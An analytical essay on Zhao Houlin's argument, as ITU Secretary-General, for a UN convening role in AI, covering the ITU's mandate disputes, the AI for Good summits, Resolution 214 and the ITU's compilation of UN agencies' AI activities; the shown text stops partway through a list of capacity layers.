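# Zhao Houlin's case for a coordinating UN role in AI governance

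## Zhao Houlin, the ITU and how UN agencies coordinate

Zhao Houlin (Houlin Zhao in UN documents) is a Chinese engineer who from 2015 to 2022 was Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. While in office, he argued that the UN system should bring governments, companies and researchers together on artificial intelligence, with the ITU as host. How modest this proposal is depends largely on what an agency like the ITU can do.

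An international body could convene, coordinate or regulate on AI. Convening means bringing the parties together to talk, with no power to bind them. Coordinating means getting separate bodies to share information, divide the work and avoid duplicating it. Regulating means setting rules that others must follow. Convening requires only that the parties attend. Coordinating requires organizations that answer to others to change their plans, and regulating requires legal authority that governments have to hand over. A call for the UN to take a role in AI could mean any of the three, and it is easy to shift between them without noticing.

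### What the ITU does, and whom it can bind

The ITU is eighty years older than the UN. Twenty European states set it up in Paris in 1865 to organize their telegraph networks, and in November 1947 it agreed with the new United Nations to become a specialized agency, according to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026), a paper on what the union's history might teach the governors of another planet. A specialized agency has its own treaty, members and budget. It works with the UN by agreement, and the UN Secretary-General cannot give it orders. (The two organizations each have a Secretary-General. António Guterres held the UN post for most of Zhao's eight years as head of the ITU.)

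The ITU has three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector allocates the radio spectrum and registers frequencies and satellite orbits, so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector writes the technical standards that let different companies' networks connect. The Telecommunication Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks and advises them on policy.

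The ITU (2019) told a UN development forum that its members were 193 governments (now 194) and some 900 companies, universities and other organizations. Most or all of the others are what the ITU's constitution calls Sector Members, which may take full part in the work of their sector, chair its meetings and help adopt its standards. Only governments vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to decide the union's mandate, budget and leadership. Companies had therefore taken part in the ITU's work, without controlling the union, well before AI came up, which is part of why its head could plausibly offer it as a meeting place.

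The ITU does regulate telecommunications. Its Radio Regulations and International Telecommunication Regulations bind every member state, and governments must impose them on the operators they authorize if those operators run international services or could interfere with another country's radio. Training a language model involves neither, so the rules don't apply to a company's model, even if its government must hold the same company's satellites to the Radio Regulations.

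Technical standards are partly a way round this. The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they are not mandatory until a state adopts them in national law. Global Partners Digital (2022), a human-rights group that works on digital policy, found that member states commonly use them when drafting legislation and regulation. An ITU standard on AI could therefore become binding on companies in some countries, if those countries chose to adopt it. The incentive to comply would probably be weaker than in telecommunications, though. The ITU attributes the general compliance with its standards to their quality and to their guarantee that networks interconnect. An operator that ignores them risks cutting itself off from other networks, whereas an AI developer that ignores a standard usually still has a working model.

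Member states could give the union more power by amending its constitution, but their record suggests they are wary of doing so. When the ITU revised the International Telecommunication Regulations in 2012, 55 of the 144 delegations with voting rights did not sign. According to Global Partners Digital, many states had feared that a resolution attached to the new text might extend the union's role to internet governance and security. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a newer body with ambitions in AI governance, classifies the ITU as a functional or technical agency rather than a general AI rule-making body. That classification is surely right under the ITU's present treaties.

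### The Secretary-General's office

Member states elect the ITU's Secretary-General by secret ballot at the Plenipotentiary Conference, with one vote each. They nominate candidates from among their own nationals. Under the ITU's *General Rules*, a candidate needs more than half of the votes, not counting abstentions. If nobody has a majority after three ballots, the two leading candidates go to a fourth. A term lasts four years, and nobody may serve more than two terms in the same post.

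Some of these elections are a formality, while others are hard fought. In Doha in November 2026, Zhao's successor, the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026) reported that the election for her deputy, held the same week, was still undecided after two ballots.

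The deputy's post matters here because the ITU has five elected officials, while other UN agencies, by the ITU's account, have one. Governments elect the Secretary-General, the deputy and a director for each of the three sectors. Zhao did not pick his deputy, Malcolm Johnson, or the directors, and they all had their own mandates from the governments that elected him. A director's statements about AI in those years are therefore weak evidence of Zhao's views, even though outsiders would have assumed that both spoke for the ITU.

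Zhao had worked at the ITU for nearly thirty years before he led it. Born in Jiangsu in 1950, he worked as an engineer in a design institute of China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, attended ITU meetings as a Chinese delegate, and joined the staff in 1986. Member states elected him head of the standardization bureau in 1998 and again in 2002. He became deputy Secretary-General in 2007 and served two terms as Secretary-General from January 2015. According to his official ITU biography, *Houlin Zhao*, he promoted a new membership category for universities while he was deputy. His career may have led him to see companies and researchers as fellow committee members, and agreement as something a patient secretariat can build, but this is a guess about his temperament.

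The constitution leaves the Secretary-General fairly little to decide alone. The Secretary-General directs the secretariat, acts as the union's legal representative, coordinates its activities with the help of the other elected officials, and prepares the information that goes into its strategic plan. The Plenipotentiary Conference sets policy. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the union, and the Secretary-General is accountable to it for the union's finances. Alexander (2026), a former US official who worked on internet governance for years, writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the Council "holds the agency’s purse strings". The constitution also forbids the Secretary-General to seek or accept instructions from any government, including, in Zhao's case, China's.

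Without the members' consent, the secretary-general can still speak, host events within the budget, make proposals and report. Zhao (2019), in *ITU Council 2019*, his address to the Council that June, shows how the office works. He listed the events the union had recently hosted, including the third AI for Good summit, and reported a balanced draft budget. He clearly wanted to change the common view of the ITU as merely a technical agency, but he could only ask the Council for help: "I count on your support and cooperation in this effort." He went on to describe a modern ITU as a leading global platform for new technologies, including AI, and thanked governments for gifts towards a new headquarters.

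Zhao had little else to rely on where AI was concerned, because ITU member states did not adopt a resolution on AI (Resolution 214) until 2022, his last year in office.

### Why UN agencies need coordination

The UN System Chief Executives Board describes a decentralized system in which each agency has its own constitution and budget and answers to its own governing body for its own remit. Guterres could therefore no more tell the ITU what to do about AI than he could tell the World Bank. This arrangement is tolerable in most fields, because health goes to one agency and aviation to another, but AI comes up in all of them.

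Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls within the remits of several UN agencies. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has an interest in it because it deals with work and labour standards. So does UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, whose 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Such software could easily violate the Recommendation's principles on accountability and transparency. The ITU might write a technical standard for it, and the UN's human rights office could reasonably ask whether it discriminates. Each agency would answer to a different set of delegates, often from different ministries of the same governments, and nobody is responsible for noticing if two of the resulting documents conflict.

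The overlap between UN agencies' work on AI is easier to document than any harm it causes. For the UN System Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), 45 UN entities answered a survey and together named over 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI or to related matters such as data, copyright and labour standards. The paper treats these as a strong foundation and recommends keeping a networked approach, with better coordination. Its writers came from agencies whose independence a more centralized arrangement would threaten, so they would be expected to prefer a network. The UN Secretary-General's outside advisory body on AI was more critical. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), says that the UN system lacks coordination because of its entities' specific mandates. The two reports largely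 agree on the facts but differ on whether the dispersed system is a strength that needs some improvement or the cause of the problem.

The UN's standing body for coordinating its agencies is the Chief Executives Board, which grew out of a committee set up in 1946. The Board brings together the heads of 31 organizations, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, twice a year, and the UN Secretary-General chairs it. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *FAQ*, programme coordination is the job of its High-level Committee on Programmes, which is made up of senior officials from the same organizations. Both bodies work by agreement. They issue guidance, endorse common papers and set up working groups, but each organization keeps its independent mandate and its own governing body controls its budget. An agency that dislikes a common plan can delay carrying it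 out, and the others can do little about it.

Under such an arrangement, a lot depends on which agency offers to do the drafting, and on AI that was often the ITU. In consultation with other agencies, the ITU coordinated a paper towards a common UN approach to AI, which went before the UN System Chief Executives Board (2019). The committee was also running separate work on the future of jobs and the future of education, and the ITU's paper had to fit around it. The ITU had also begun, in 2018, to publish a compilation of what UN bodies were doing on AI.

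In October 2020 the committee created a time-limited working group on AI, led jointly by the ITU and UNESCO. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, its terms of reference were to exchange information, strengthen the UN's internal capacity and help agencies cooperate in training and support for member states. The group wrote the 2024 white paper. The committee has since ended the group's mandate under its own authority, but according to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, the group continues as a standing mechanism of more than 50 UN entities, with the ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. None of this coordination required the ITU to have authority over anyone.

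### The first AI for Good summit

Two years before that 2019 paper, the ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit at its headquarters in Geneva, from 7 to 9 June 2017. It organized the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions for technical feats, and twenty UN agencies took part as partners. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), over 500 people attended, including researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Cambridge, executives from Microsoft, Google and Facebook, and senior UN officials. Companies also sponsored the summit.

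The summit's stated purpose was to speed up the development of AI tools against problems such as poverty, hunger and disease, and to spread access to them. The organizers tied these aims to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030. In their joint foreword, Zhao and Marcus Shingles, the head of XPRIZE, wrote that AI would deliver a better life for all only if government, industry and civil society worked together on its benefits and risks. They also called the summit the first event to launch an inclusive global dialogue on AI for the benefit of humanity. This was praise for their own event, and the claim depends heavily on the word "inclusive". Guterres made a narrower offer in his opening address: "The UN stands ready to be a universal platform for discussion."

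A fair amount of the discussion at the summit was about rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said that no multilateral standards or regulations covered military uses of AI. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, a UN unit that works with big data, could foresee international "soft law" and potentially a convention on AI. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that any fixed set of rules would quickly fall behind the technology. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University saw many overlapping regimes for AI already, and wanted a global knowledge alliance so that people would at least have a clear sense of where the technology stood. The summit had no means of deciding between these views. It produced a report with proposals for further collaboration, and it became a series.

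## Zhao's argument for the UN as convener, and the dispute over the ITU's mandate

Zhao gave fuller reasons for a UN role in AI around the second and third summits, in 2018 and 2019. When the ITU announced the second summit in February 2018, he described the union as "providing a neutral platform for international dialogue", which he hoped would build a common understanding of what emerging AI technologies could do. In the same press release, ITU's *2nd ‘AI for Good Global Summit’ takes action* (2018), he said the ITU aimed to guide AI innovation towards the Sustainable Development Goals. These aims are in slight tension, because guiding a technology requires a view on where it should go, which a neutral host does not take. Zhao could have replied that every UN member had already agreed to the goals, so steering towards them favoured nobody, but that reply holds only as long as people agree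 on what the goals require.

Zhao was more worried in his editorial for *Artificial intelligence for global good* (2018), an issue of the union's magazine, ITU News. He listed security risks and other problems of trust, growing inequality and disruption to employment, and thought that dealing with these might be as difficult as delivering the benefits. Both would need "unprecedented collaboration", a phrase he used again the following year. In an interview in the same issue, Chaesub Lee, then director of the ITU's standardization bureau, said that the UN could convene everyone with a stake in AI "in an impartial debate" and that discussion there would build cohesion in policy approaches. Zhao may well have agreed, but nothing in his editorial is as close to a call for coordination as Lee's remark about cohesion.

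Zhao opened the second summit on 15 May 2018. Saez (2018) reported in *Artificial Intelligence For Good* that he warned that the spread of AI into everyday life had serious implications for privacy and security, then described how it could help with crop yields, disaster management and medical diagnosis. He also praised the "wealth of expertise" that so many UN agencies brought to the debate. He told the press, in ITU's *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018), that the summit would find practical applications of AI. On 17 May, in his message for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, *Enabling the positive use of Artificial Intelligence for All* (2018), he said he wanted the ITU to work with researchers, industry, governments and other UN agencies "to facilitate the AI development". Here he sounds like someone promoting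 a technology, which is a little at odds with the editorial.

Zhao gave his longest list of risks when he opened the third summit on 28 May 2019. According to ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019), he named privacy, trust, job displacement, bias in algorithms, autonomous weapons and social manipulation, and said that "no one nation, no one organization, no one company and no one community" could meet these challenges alone. ITU's *Here’s what the UN is doing to leverage AI for good* includes a foreword to the ITU's compilation of UN work on AI. The foreword has almost the same sentence, so it is probably his too. It adds that the UN system has an important role in "balancing technological progress with social progress", with the ITU at the forefront.

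After that summit Zhao made a more specific proposal. He said in an ITU statement that AI and data needed to be "a shared resource" if people were serious about scaling up AI for good. The summit's supporters were planning an "AI Commons", a common stock of datasets, models, software and computing resources for people with a problem to solve. This would require much more than hosting discussions, because somebody would have to give up data or pay for the computers. Zhao did not say who would be obliged to contribute, and the plan relied on partnerships.

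Zhao said much less about AI to the ITU Council, mentioning it only in passing in his June 2019 address. When he said there that he wanted the ITU to be seen as more than a technical agency, he was talking about its work in developing countries, not seeking authority over AI.

None of these statements includes a call for binding rules, but other speakers at the same summits went further. In 2018 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, called for governments to have "the appropriate guardrails in place", and Mukhisa Kituyi of the UN's trade and development body wanted the lack of regulatory frameworks and privacy laws to be addressed, as Saez reported. Guterres went furthest, in a message to the 2019 summit quoted in UN News' *Artificial intelligence summit focuses on fighting hunger, climate crisis*. He wanted self-regulation alongside "legally binding laws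 and instruments when needed", and gave lethal autonomous weapons as the example. Zhao listed autonomous weapons among the challenges at the same event but did not propose a law against them.

### The argument and its weak points

Zhao never set his case out as a formal argument, but his statements, with some help from Lee's, fit together as follows:

1. AI raises problems that no country or company can solve alone.
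2. To deal with them, governments, companies and researchers need a common understanding of the technology.
3. The UN can host that discussion impartially and can include poorer countries.
4. Within the UN, the ITU should be the host, because it is the agency for information and communication technologies.

The claim that nobody can cope alone is true of some of the risks on Zhao's list and doubtful for others. Autonomous weapons are the clearest case for cooperation, since a state that gives them up while its rivals don't may put itself at a disadvantage. But a government can ban biased software for ranking job applicants on its own, and if it does nothing, the reason is more likely to be domestic politics or a shortage of regulators than the lack of an international forum. International help could still matter to countries with few regulators, which was roughly Kituyi's point, but the help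 they need is training and money.

A common understanding of AI would help most where people disagree about the facts. But some of the disagreement is about who should have power over the technology, and more discussion of that may only clarify the positions. Common Dreams reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He objected to bureaucracy and centralized control, and a better briefing on AI's capabilities seems unlikely to change that objection.

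Zhao's case is strongest on inclusion. In May 2019, the G7 discussed AI at a ministerial meeting in Paris, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles. Zhao's deputy, Johnson (2019), in *G7 Digital Ministerial Meeting*, told the ministers in Paris that marginalizing countries with low technological capabilities was a significant risk, and committed the ITU to "collaboration, coordination and cooperation" among the organizations working on AI. Most of the countries at risk were not represented at the meeting. The UN's advisory body later counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. According to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, the body also wrote in a presentation that no other institution had the UN's inclusiveness, legitimacy and "global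 convening power". That claim is weaker evidence than the count of countries, because the UN Secretary-General appointed the body and it was likely to favor the UN.

Membership doesn't guarantee attendance, as Zhao acknowledged. The 2018 summit drew more than 800 participants from more than 60 countries, but in his closing speech, preserved as raw captions in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), he admitted that few had come from Africa. He had promoted the event at a meeting there only the week before, too late for most experts to make the trip. "We have to work much harder," he said. A year later the ITU reported more than 2,000 participants from over 120 countries. Attendance had broadened, although these figures don't show who spoke or whose projects found backers.

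The weakest part of Zhao's argument is the choice of the ITU. Hardly any of the risks he named are telecommunications problems, and most fall to other agencies, such as the UN's disarmament bodies in the case of weapons. The ITU has expertise in security and the technical side of privacy, but these are a small part of his list. It also had a building in Geneva, companies among its members and a conference that 37 other UN agencies had joined as partners by 2019. These are good reasons to let the ITU run the event, but they give it no particular claim to lead on the substance. Zhao's own praise for the other agencies' expertise tends to support that reading.

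The UN Secretariat was another possible host. According to Devex, the advisory body proposed a "small, agile" AI office there to prepare for broader reforms. The office would answer to the UN Secretary-General, whose remit covers weapons and human rights as well as development, so it would suit the risks Zhao listed better than a telecommunications agency does. But it would have to build from scratch the relations with companies that the ITU already had.

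### One forum or many

Researchers have argued about whether AI needs a central international body. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew lessons from the history of other international regimes. They found that a central body would have more political weight and would spare governments the cost of following many separate processes. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it would face a dilemma over membership, because strict rules keep states away and rules that every state can accept tend to be weak. They thought locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation, which they expected to persist for the time being.

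Zhao's proposal avoids the dilemma by giving up strict rules. Any state can attend a non-binding summit, and such a summit creates little that could be locked in. But because it binds nobody, it also lacks most of the political weight that makes a central body attractive. The UN General Assembly made a similar trade-off in 2024, when over 120 states co-sponsored its first resolution on AI. It set out principles but created no binding rules and started no process for drafting any.

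In *Global AI governance* (2024), Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues argued that competition between states made the ambitious new institutions others had called for unrealistic, and that governments would do better to strengthen existing bodies and the coordination between them. Theirs is the scholarly position most favourable to Zhao's idea, because it treats a network of agencies as worth improving, but it doesn't settle which agency should coordinate the network, or whether one needs to.

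A network also lets states choose the forum that suits them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp call this forum shopping and think it can do good as well as harm. Forum shopping partly explains why a proposal as mild as Zhao's met resistance. A government that prefers the OECD's approach to AI has reason to worry about any growth in the ITU's role, even if that growth begins with a conference.

### How neutral was the platform?

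Some Western critics doubted Zhao's neutrality because he is Chinese, and the sharpest disputes were over telecommunications. In April 2019, while the United States was urging its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, he told reporters that there was so far no proof against Huawei's equipment and that blacklisting it without proof was unfair, according to Reuters. A Chinese head of the ITU was bound to attract suspicion by defending a Chinese supplier, but an official of any nationality could have argued that accusers should produce evidence. The remark is also little indication of how he ran the AI summits.

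China's influence in the ITU doesn't depend on who leads it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, China has understood that standards bodies make the real decisions when treaties are out of reach. The article quotes Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity. He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his friends in China "have organized themselves". If he is right, part of the imbalance comes from Western companies staying away, and a different Secretary-General would have limited power to change that.

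The summits' funding raises a more ordinary doubt about their neutrality. Saudi Arabia and the consultancy PwC were gold sponsors in 2018, and a PwC executive wrote an article for the magazine issue that Zhao introduced. In 2019 Microsoft was "Platinum Sponsor and Strategic Partner", and one of its executive vice-presidents was on the list of speakers. The ITU published all of this, and a summit about AI would have had little point without the companies that build it. Still, a platform that takes money from some participants is less neutral than Zhao's phrase suggests.

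### The dispute over the mandate

The main objection to the ITU's role is that governments set it up to deal with telecommunications and never gave it responsibility for AI policy. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, observed that member states increasingly saw the ITU as the UN's technology policy branch, although its formal mandate still covered only telecommunications. The group's examples included the AI summit and the ITU's work on electronic payments, cybersecurity and privacy in cloud computing.

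Governments tried and failed to settle the matter at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai in late 2018. The draft resolution on AI was among the most contentious items there, according to *Takeaways from ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2018* (2018) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018*, from the European registry's RIPE Labs, reports that some delegations wanted the text to limit the ITU's activities and specifically to exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies". Others would not accept the limit, and the final plenary scrapped the resolution. The term "frontier technologies" also failed because delegates thought it could extend the union's work to fields such as biotechnology.

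The outcome left the ITU with neither an explicit mandate on AI nor an explicit prohibition. The same conference re-elected Zhao unopposed, and six months later he hosted the largest AI for Good summit so far. Most governments evidently didn't mind the ITU convening people to talk about AI, but they could not agree on how much further it might go. This may be part of why Zhao avoided the subject of rules.

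Member states agreed on an AI resolution in Bucharest in 2022, a few months before Zhao left office. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, Anthony Rutkowski of Netmagic Associates traces it to two proposals, one from the United States and Canada and the other from European governments. Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), is narrow, as its title suggests. Under it, the ITU is to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", within its mandate and core competencies. This work should focus on networks that can support AI and on using AI to make networks more efficient.

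The text also lists other bodies that were working on AI principles and standards, including UNESCO and the OECD, so it is hard to read as giving the ITU a leading role. It does not mention governance, regulation or ethics. But member states did instruct the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies through the AI for Good platform, which gave Zhao's successor the backing of a resolution that Zhao had lacked during his five years of convening. Delegates seem to have got past the Dubai deadlock by describing what the ITU should do without listing what it must not do.

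Governments then argued over what that description should cover. Australia, Canada and the United States took the narrow reading in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), a draft resolution for the union's standards assembly that covered only AI "in support of telecommunications/ICT". Several African and Arab governments wanted more help with AI. Egypt and others submitted the *Draft New Resolution on AI for Development* (2025) to the ITU's development conference, which adopted a resolution after Egypt addressed other delegations' concerns. iAfrica reported that, under the resolution, the Development Sector will provide technical assistance and training, especially to developing countries. Poorer members seem to value this part of Zhao's case most, and it requires no authority over anyone's AI.

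Meanwhile, the secretariat had come to describe its work in broader terms than those of the resolution. In 2026 the Secretary-General's report to the Council, ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, grouped the union's AI activities under three headings, including "Standards and Policy", and noted a request for additional money. A government that feared a gradual expansion of the ITU's mandate could cite that heading as evidence.

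On 25 October 2026, two weeks before the Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha, the United States filed an amendment to Resolution 214 as an addendum to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). According to CircleID, the amendment would have prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and removed references to shared concerns. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout. This change followed an executive order of September 2026 that required US agencies to use the new term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Rutkowski, who wanted to keep the resolution, called the five rival proposals modest. They came from African, Arab and European groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

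The United States deliberately chose to work through a resolution. In its main document, it proposed no change to the ITU's constitution and convention, arguing that members could alter the union's direction more effectively by revising resolutions. In a separate paper on the strategic plan, it asked for text that concentrated on the ITU's "core mission and goals". The United States had helped write Resolution 214 four years earlier, so its new position was a reversal, and it also revived the exclusion that had caused the Dubai text to fail.

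Such a ban would have covered more than regulation, which the ITU wasn't doing anyway. "Supporting" work on AI ethics could easily include hosting a summit session about it or preparing a paper for other UN agencies. Most governments had found Zhao's proposal tolerable because talking is so much weaker than rule-making, but the American wording would have restricted both with little distinction.

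In Doha, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand the union's work on AI. Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists as priorities the secure and interoperable use of AI, international standards and best practices that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help for developing countries in building skills, but nothing on AI governance or ethics. The list still uses the term "AI", which suggests that the American renaming failed, but it is weak evidence of whether any of the prohibition survived in the resolution. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27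 November and restricted access to authorized users.

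## The yearly compilation of UN AI activities and the work with UNESCO

The ITU's mandate on AI was disputed, but it didn't need a vote from governments to ask other UN agencies what they were already doing with AI. It began asking at the second AI for Good summit in Geneva, where it met 32 partner agencies on 16 May 2018 to discuss their roles in AI. Afterwards 27 UN bodies, including the ITU, each wrote a report of about two pages. These reports make up the ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2018* (2018).

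The agencies all used the same form, which had headings for their AI activities, the Sustainable Development Goals those activities served, links and a contact person. Zhao chaired a two-hour meeting to discuss the compilation at 7:30 a.m. on 24 September 2018, at the UN Population Fund in New York. The agencies agreed to share it with all members of the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN organizations coordinate.

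The ITU wanted to learn the nature and scale of each agency's work so that the agencies could collaborate further. It wrote in the introduction that it did not intend the compilation to be exhaustive. In his foreword, Zhao again used the phrase "unprecedented collaboration" and promised to keep working with "sister UN agencies" towards a common understanding of AI. In his speeches he said that governments, companies and researchers needed that understanding, and the compilation implies that the UN's own agencies needed it too.

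### Two entries from 2018

One of the most concrete entries came from the organization that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, and about 90% of them were running in 2018. Different facilities detect tremors in the ground, sound in the sea, very low-pitched sound in the air, or radioactive traces. The data go to a centre in Vienna. A single earthquake or explosion produces signals at many stations at different times, mixed with noise and signals from other events, so the centre has to work out which signals belong together and what caused them. It had been doing this with a system of fixed rules.

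Since 2011 the organization had been developing a replacement called NET-VISA with Stuart Russell and Nimar Arora of the University of California, Berkeley. The software uses a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain things depend on one another. An ordinary Bayesian network starts from a known list of things, but nobody knows in advance how many earthquakes or explosions happened in a given hour. NET-VISA therefore uses an extension that also treats the existence of each event as uncertain. In effect, it looks for the set of events that best explains what the stations recorded.

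The organization put NET-VISA into operation in 2017, at first as an aid to its human analysts. NET-VISA found about 10–15% more events than the rule-based system, with a similar percentage of false alarms. The false-alarm rate matters because almost any detector finds more events if its operators make it more sensitive. The figures are the organization's own, and the entry cites a 2013 journal article on the method but doesn't give the data behind them.

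UNESCO's entry consists mostly of plans and includes no software or results. The plans are for a conference in Paris on the ethics of AI, regional discussions in Sri Lanka and Morocco, advice to governments, model curricula, and a Mobile Learning Week in 2019 on AI in education. The entry also mentions, as a "possible goal", that UNESCO's governing bodies might consider a "normative instrument" on AI ethics, meaning an agreed text that sets standards for governments.

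The other entries vary just as much. The UN's HIV/AIDS programme had only started to evaluate whether AI might be useful. The civil aviation agency was testing a program that could tell staff whether they were on leave that day. The refugee agency was building a system to screen its own job candidates, similar to software that the ILO or the human rights office might want to examine. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, which has regulatory power, had decided not to act on AI in vehicles because rules would be "premature".

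### What the numbers count

The compilation became a yearly publication, and Zhao signed the forewords to the first four editions. The agencies agreed to make ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2019* (2019) public as well as share it with the Board. The ITU began counting projects in the 2020 edition (2020) and added statistics about them in the 2021 edition (2021). Zhao's successor, Bogdan-Martin, introduced the 2022 edition (2023) and the 2023 edition (2024). The newest edition (2025) covers 2024 and runs to 500 pages.

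| Edition | Contributing bodies | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| ITU 2018 | 27 | no count |
| ITU 2019 | 36 | no count |
| ITU 2020 | 36 | about 260 |
| ITU 2021 | 40 | 228 |
| ITU 2022 | 40 | 281 |
| ITU 2023 | 47 | 408 |
| ITU 2024 | 53 | 729 |

The growth is partly real, but the project counts measure it poorly. A "project" can be a nuclear-monitoring system or a chatbot for job applicants. In 2021 the total fell although more bodies took part. The ITU suggested possible reasons, such as a shift to short prototypes or the fact that many earlier entries had been meetings. Seven of that year's entries were repeated from the previous year because the bodies concerned had sent no update. The ITU later attributed some of the fluctuation to changes in staff and in how much agencies report.

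Even the ITU's figures are inconsistent. In a speech on the ITU's website, Bogdan-Martin described the 400-odd projects in the 2023 edition as "twice as many as last year", but the edition itself gives an increase of 45%.

### What a list can and cannot do

Such a list is useful for finding people. The UN Environment Programme used its 2018 entry to invite other agencies to join its plan for monitoring surface water with AI, and an agency with a similar interest would have known whom to contact. ITU (2025) describes the compilation as the UN's only directory of its kind on AI. It must save new officials in small agencies a lot of searching.

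There is less sign that the compilation led agencies to work together more. According to the ITU, almost 40% of projects involved cooperation with other UN bodies in 2022, and nearly 30% did a year later. That is roughly 110 joint projects in the first year and 120 in the second, so nearly all of the growth came from work that agencies did without one another. Incomplete reporting may explain some of this.

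Nobody seems to have checked the entries closely. In the 2020 edition, the nuclear-test-ban organization's first project has the title "To detect fall army worm damage using a mobile application". That title belongs to a Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) project on a crop pest, while the text underneath is about classifying seismic signals. The same mistake is in the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions. The newer format made projects easier to count, but in the 2020 edition it left out NET-VISA's detection figures, the only result that showed whether the project was any good. That edition described the software merely as an improvement of the current rule-based system.

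The ITU did begin to use the compilation to point out gaps, and in 2021 it listed five development goals that needed more attention: hunger, clean water, clean energy, ocean life and life on land. Hunger came off the list in 2022, but the other four stayed on it in both 2022 and 2023. It's debatable whether the UN should want AI projects spread evenly across the goals, since AI may be less useful for some of them. But if the ITU wanted to change priorities, publishing the gaps had a limited effect.

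Duplication is even harder to fix, because somebody has to give up a project. In 2018 UN Global Pulse was training neural networks to find shelters in satellite images, the UN Population Fund was mapping settlements partly from satellite images, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) had mapped a refugee settlement in Uganda with the refugee agency. These projects may have complemented one another. A reader of the compilation could notice that they were similar, but neither the reader nor the ITU could merge them.

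The UN has since turned the list into a searchable database. In 2020 the ITU planned an online platform with the UN Environment Programme for 2021, including a standard catalogue of every agency's AI capabilities. The High-level Committee on Programmes asked for a common platform in October 2024. ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* reports that UNDP, the ITU and UNESCO opened the database on 15 December 2025 with over 750 initiatives. Scarabino (2026), in *AI for Good Member States Briefing*, put the total at more than 785, from 55 UN entities.

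The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI's *UN AI Resource Hub* (2025) lists "reducing duplication" as one of its aims. Agencies submit and update their own entries, so searching the hub should turn up similar projects much faster than reading through 500 pages of text. The agency that runs a project still decides whether to drop it.

### The 2019 plan

The ITU's other main product under Zhao, the UN Chief Executives Board's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019), was meant to influence what agencies did next. The paper, which the ITU coordinated for the heads of UN organizations, is an internal plan for helping countries, especially poorer ones, use AI and limit its risks.

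The High-level Committee on Programmes reached the plan in three steps, starting with principles to guide the UN's own direction on AI, followed by a framework for joint action and then concrete measures for developing countries. After seeing an interim draft, it approved the principles and the framework but told the ITU to finish the measures with clearer priorities and more attention to the "bottom billion", people living in extreme poverty. One of the ten final principles requires agencies to consider other technologies before choosing AI, a sensible precaution given the enthusiasm for AI at the time.

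Ryan Budish and Urs Gasser of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society wrote an independent contribution at the ITU's request in August 2018, which the UN Chief Executives Board credited as "key to the role of ITU" in leading the work. The ITU's use of outside experts fits the main weakness in Zhao's case, that the ITU had no particular claim to lead on the substance of AI policy, though a coordinator can rely on others for expertise if it knows whom to ask.

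The plan divides the capacity that countries need into four layers:

- **Infrastructure:** internet access and computing power.
- **Data:** datasets that are open and represent the people concerned, with protection for privacy.
- **Human capital and social capabilities:** technical skills, research, and officials who understand the technology.
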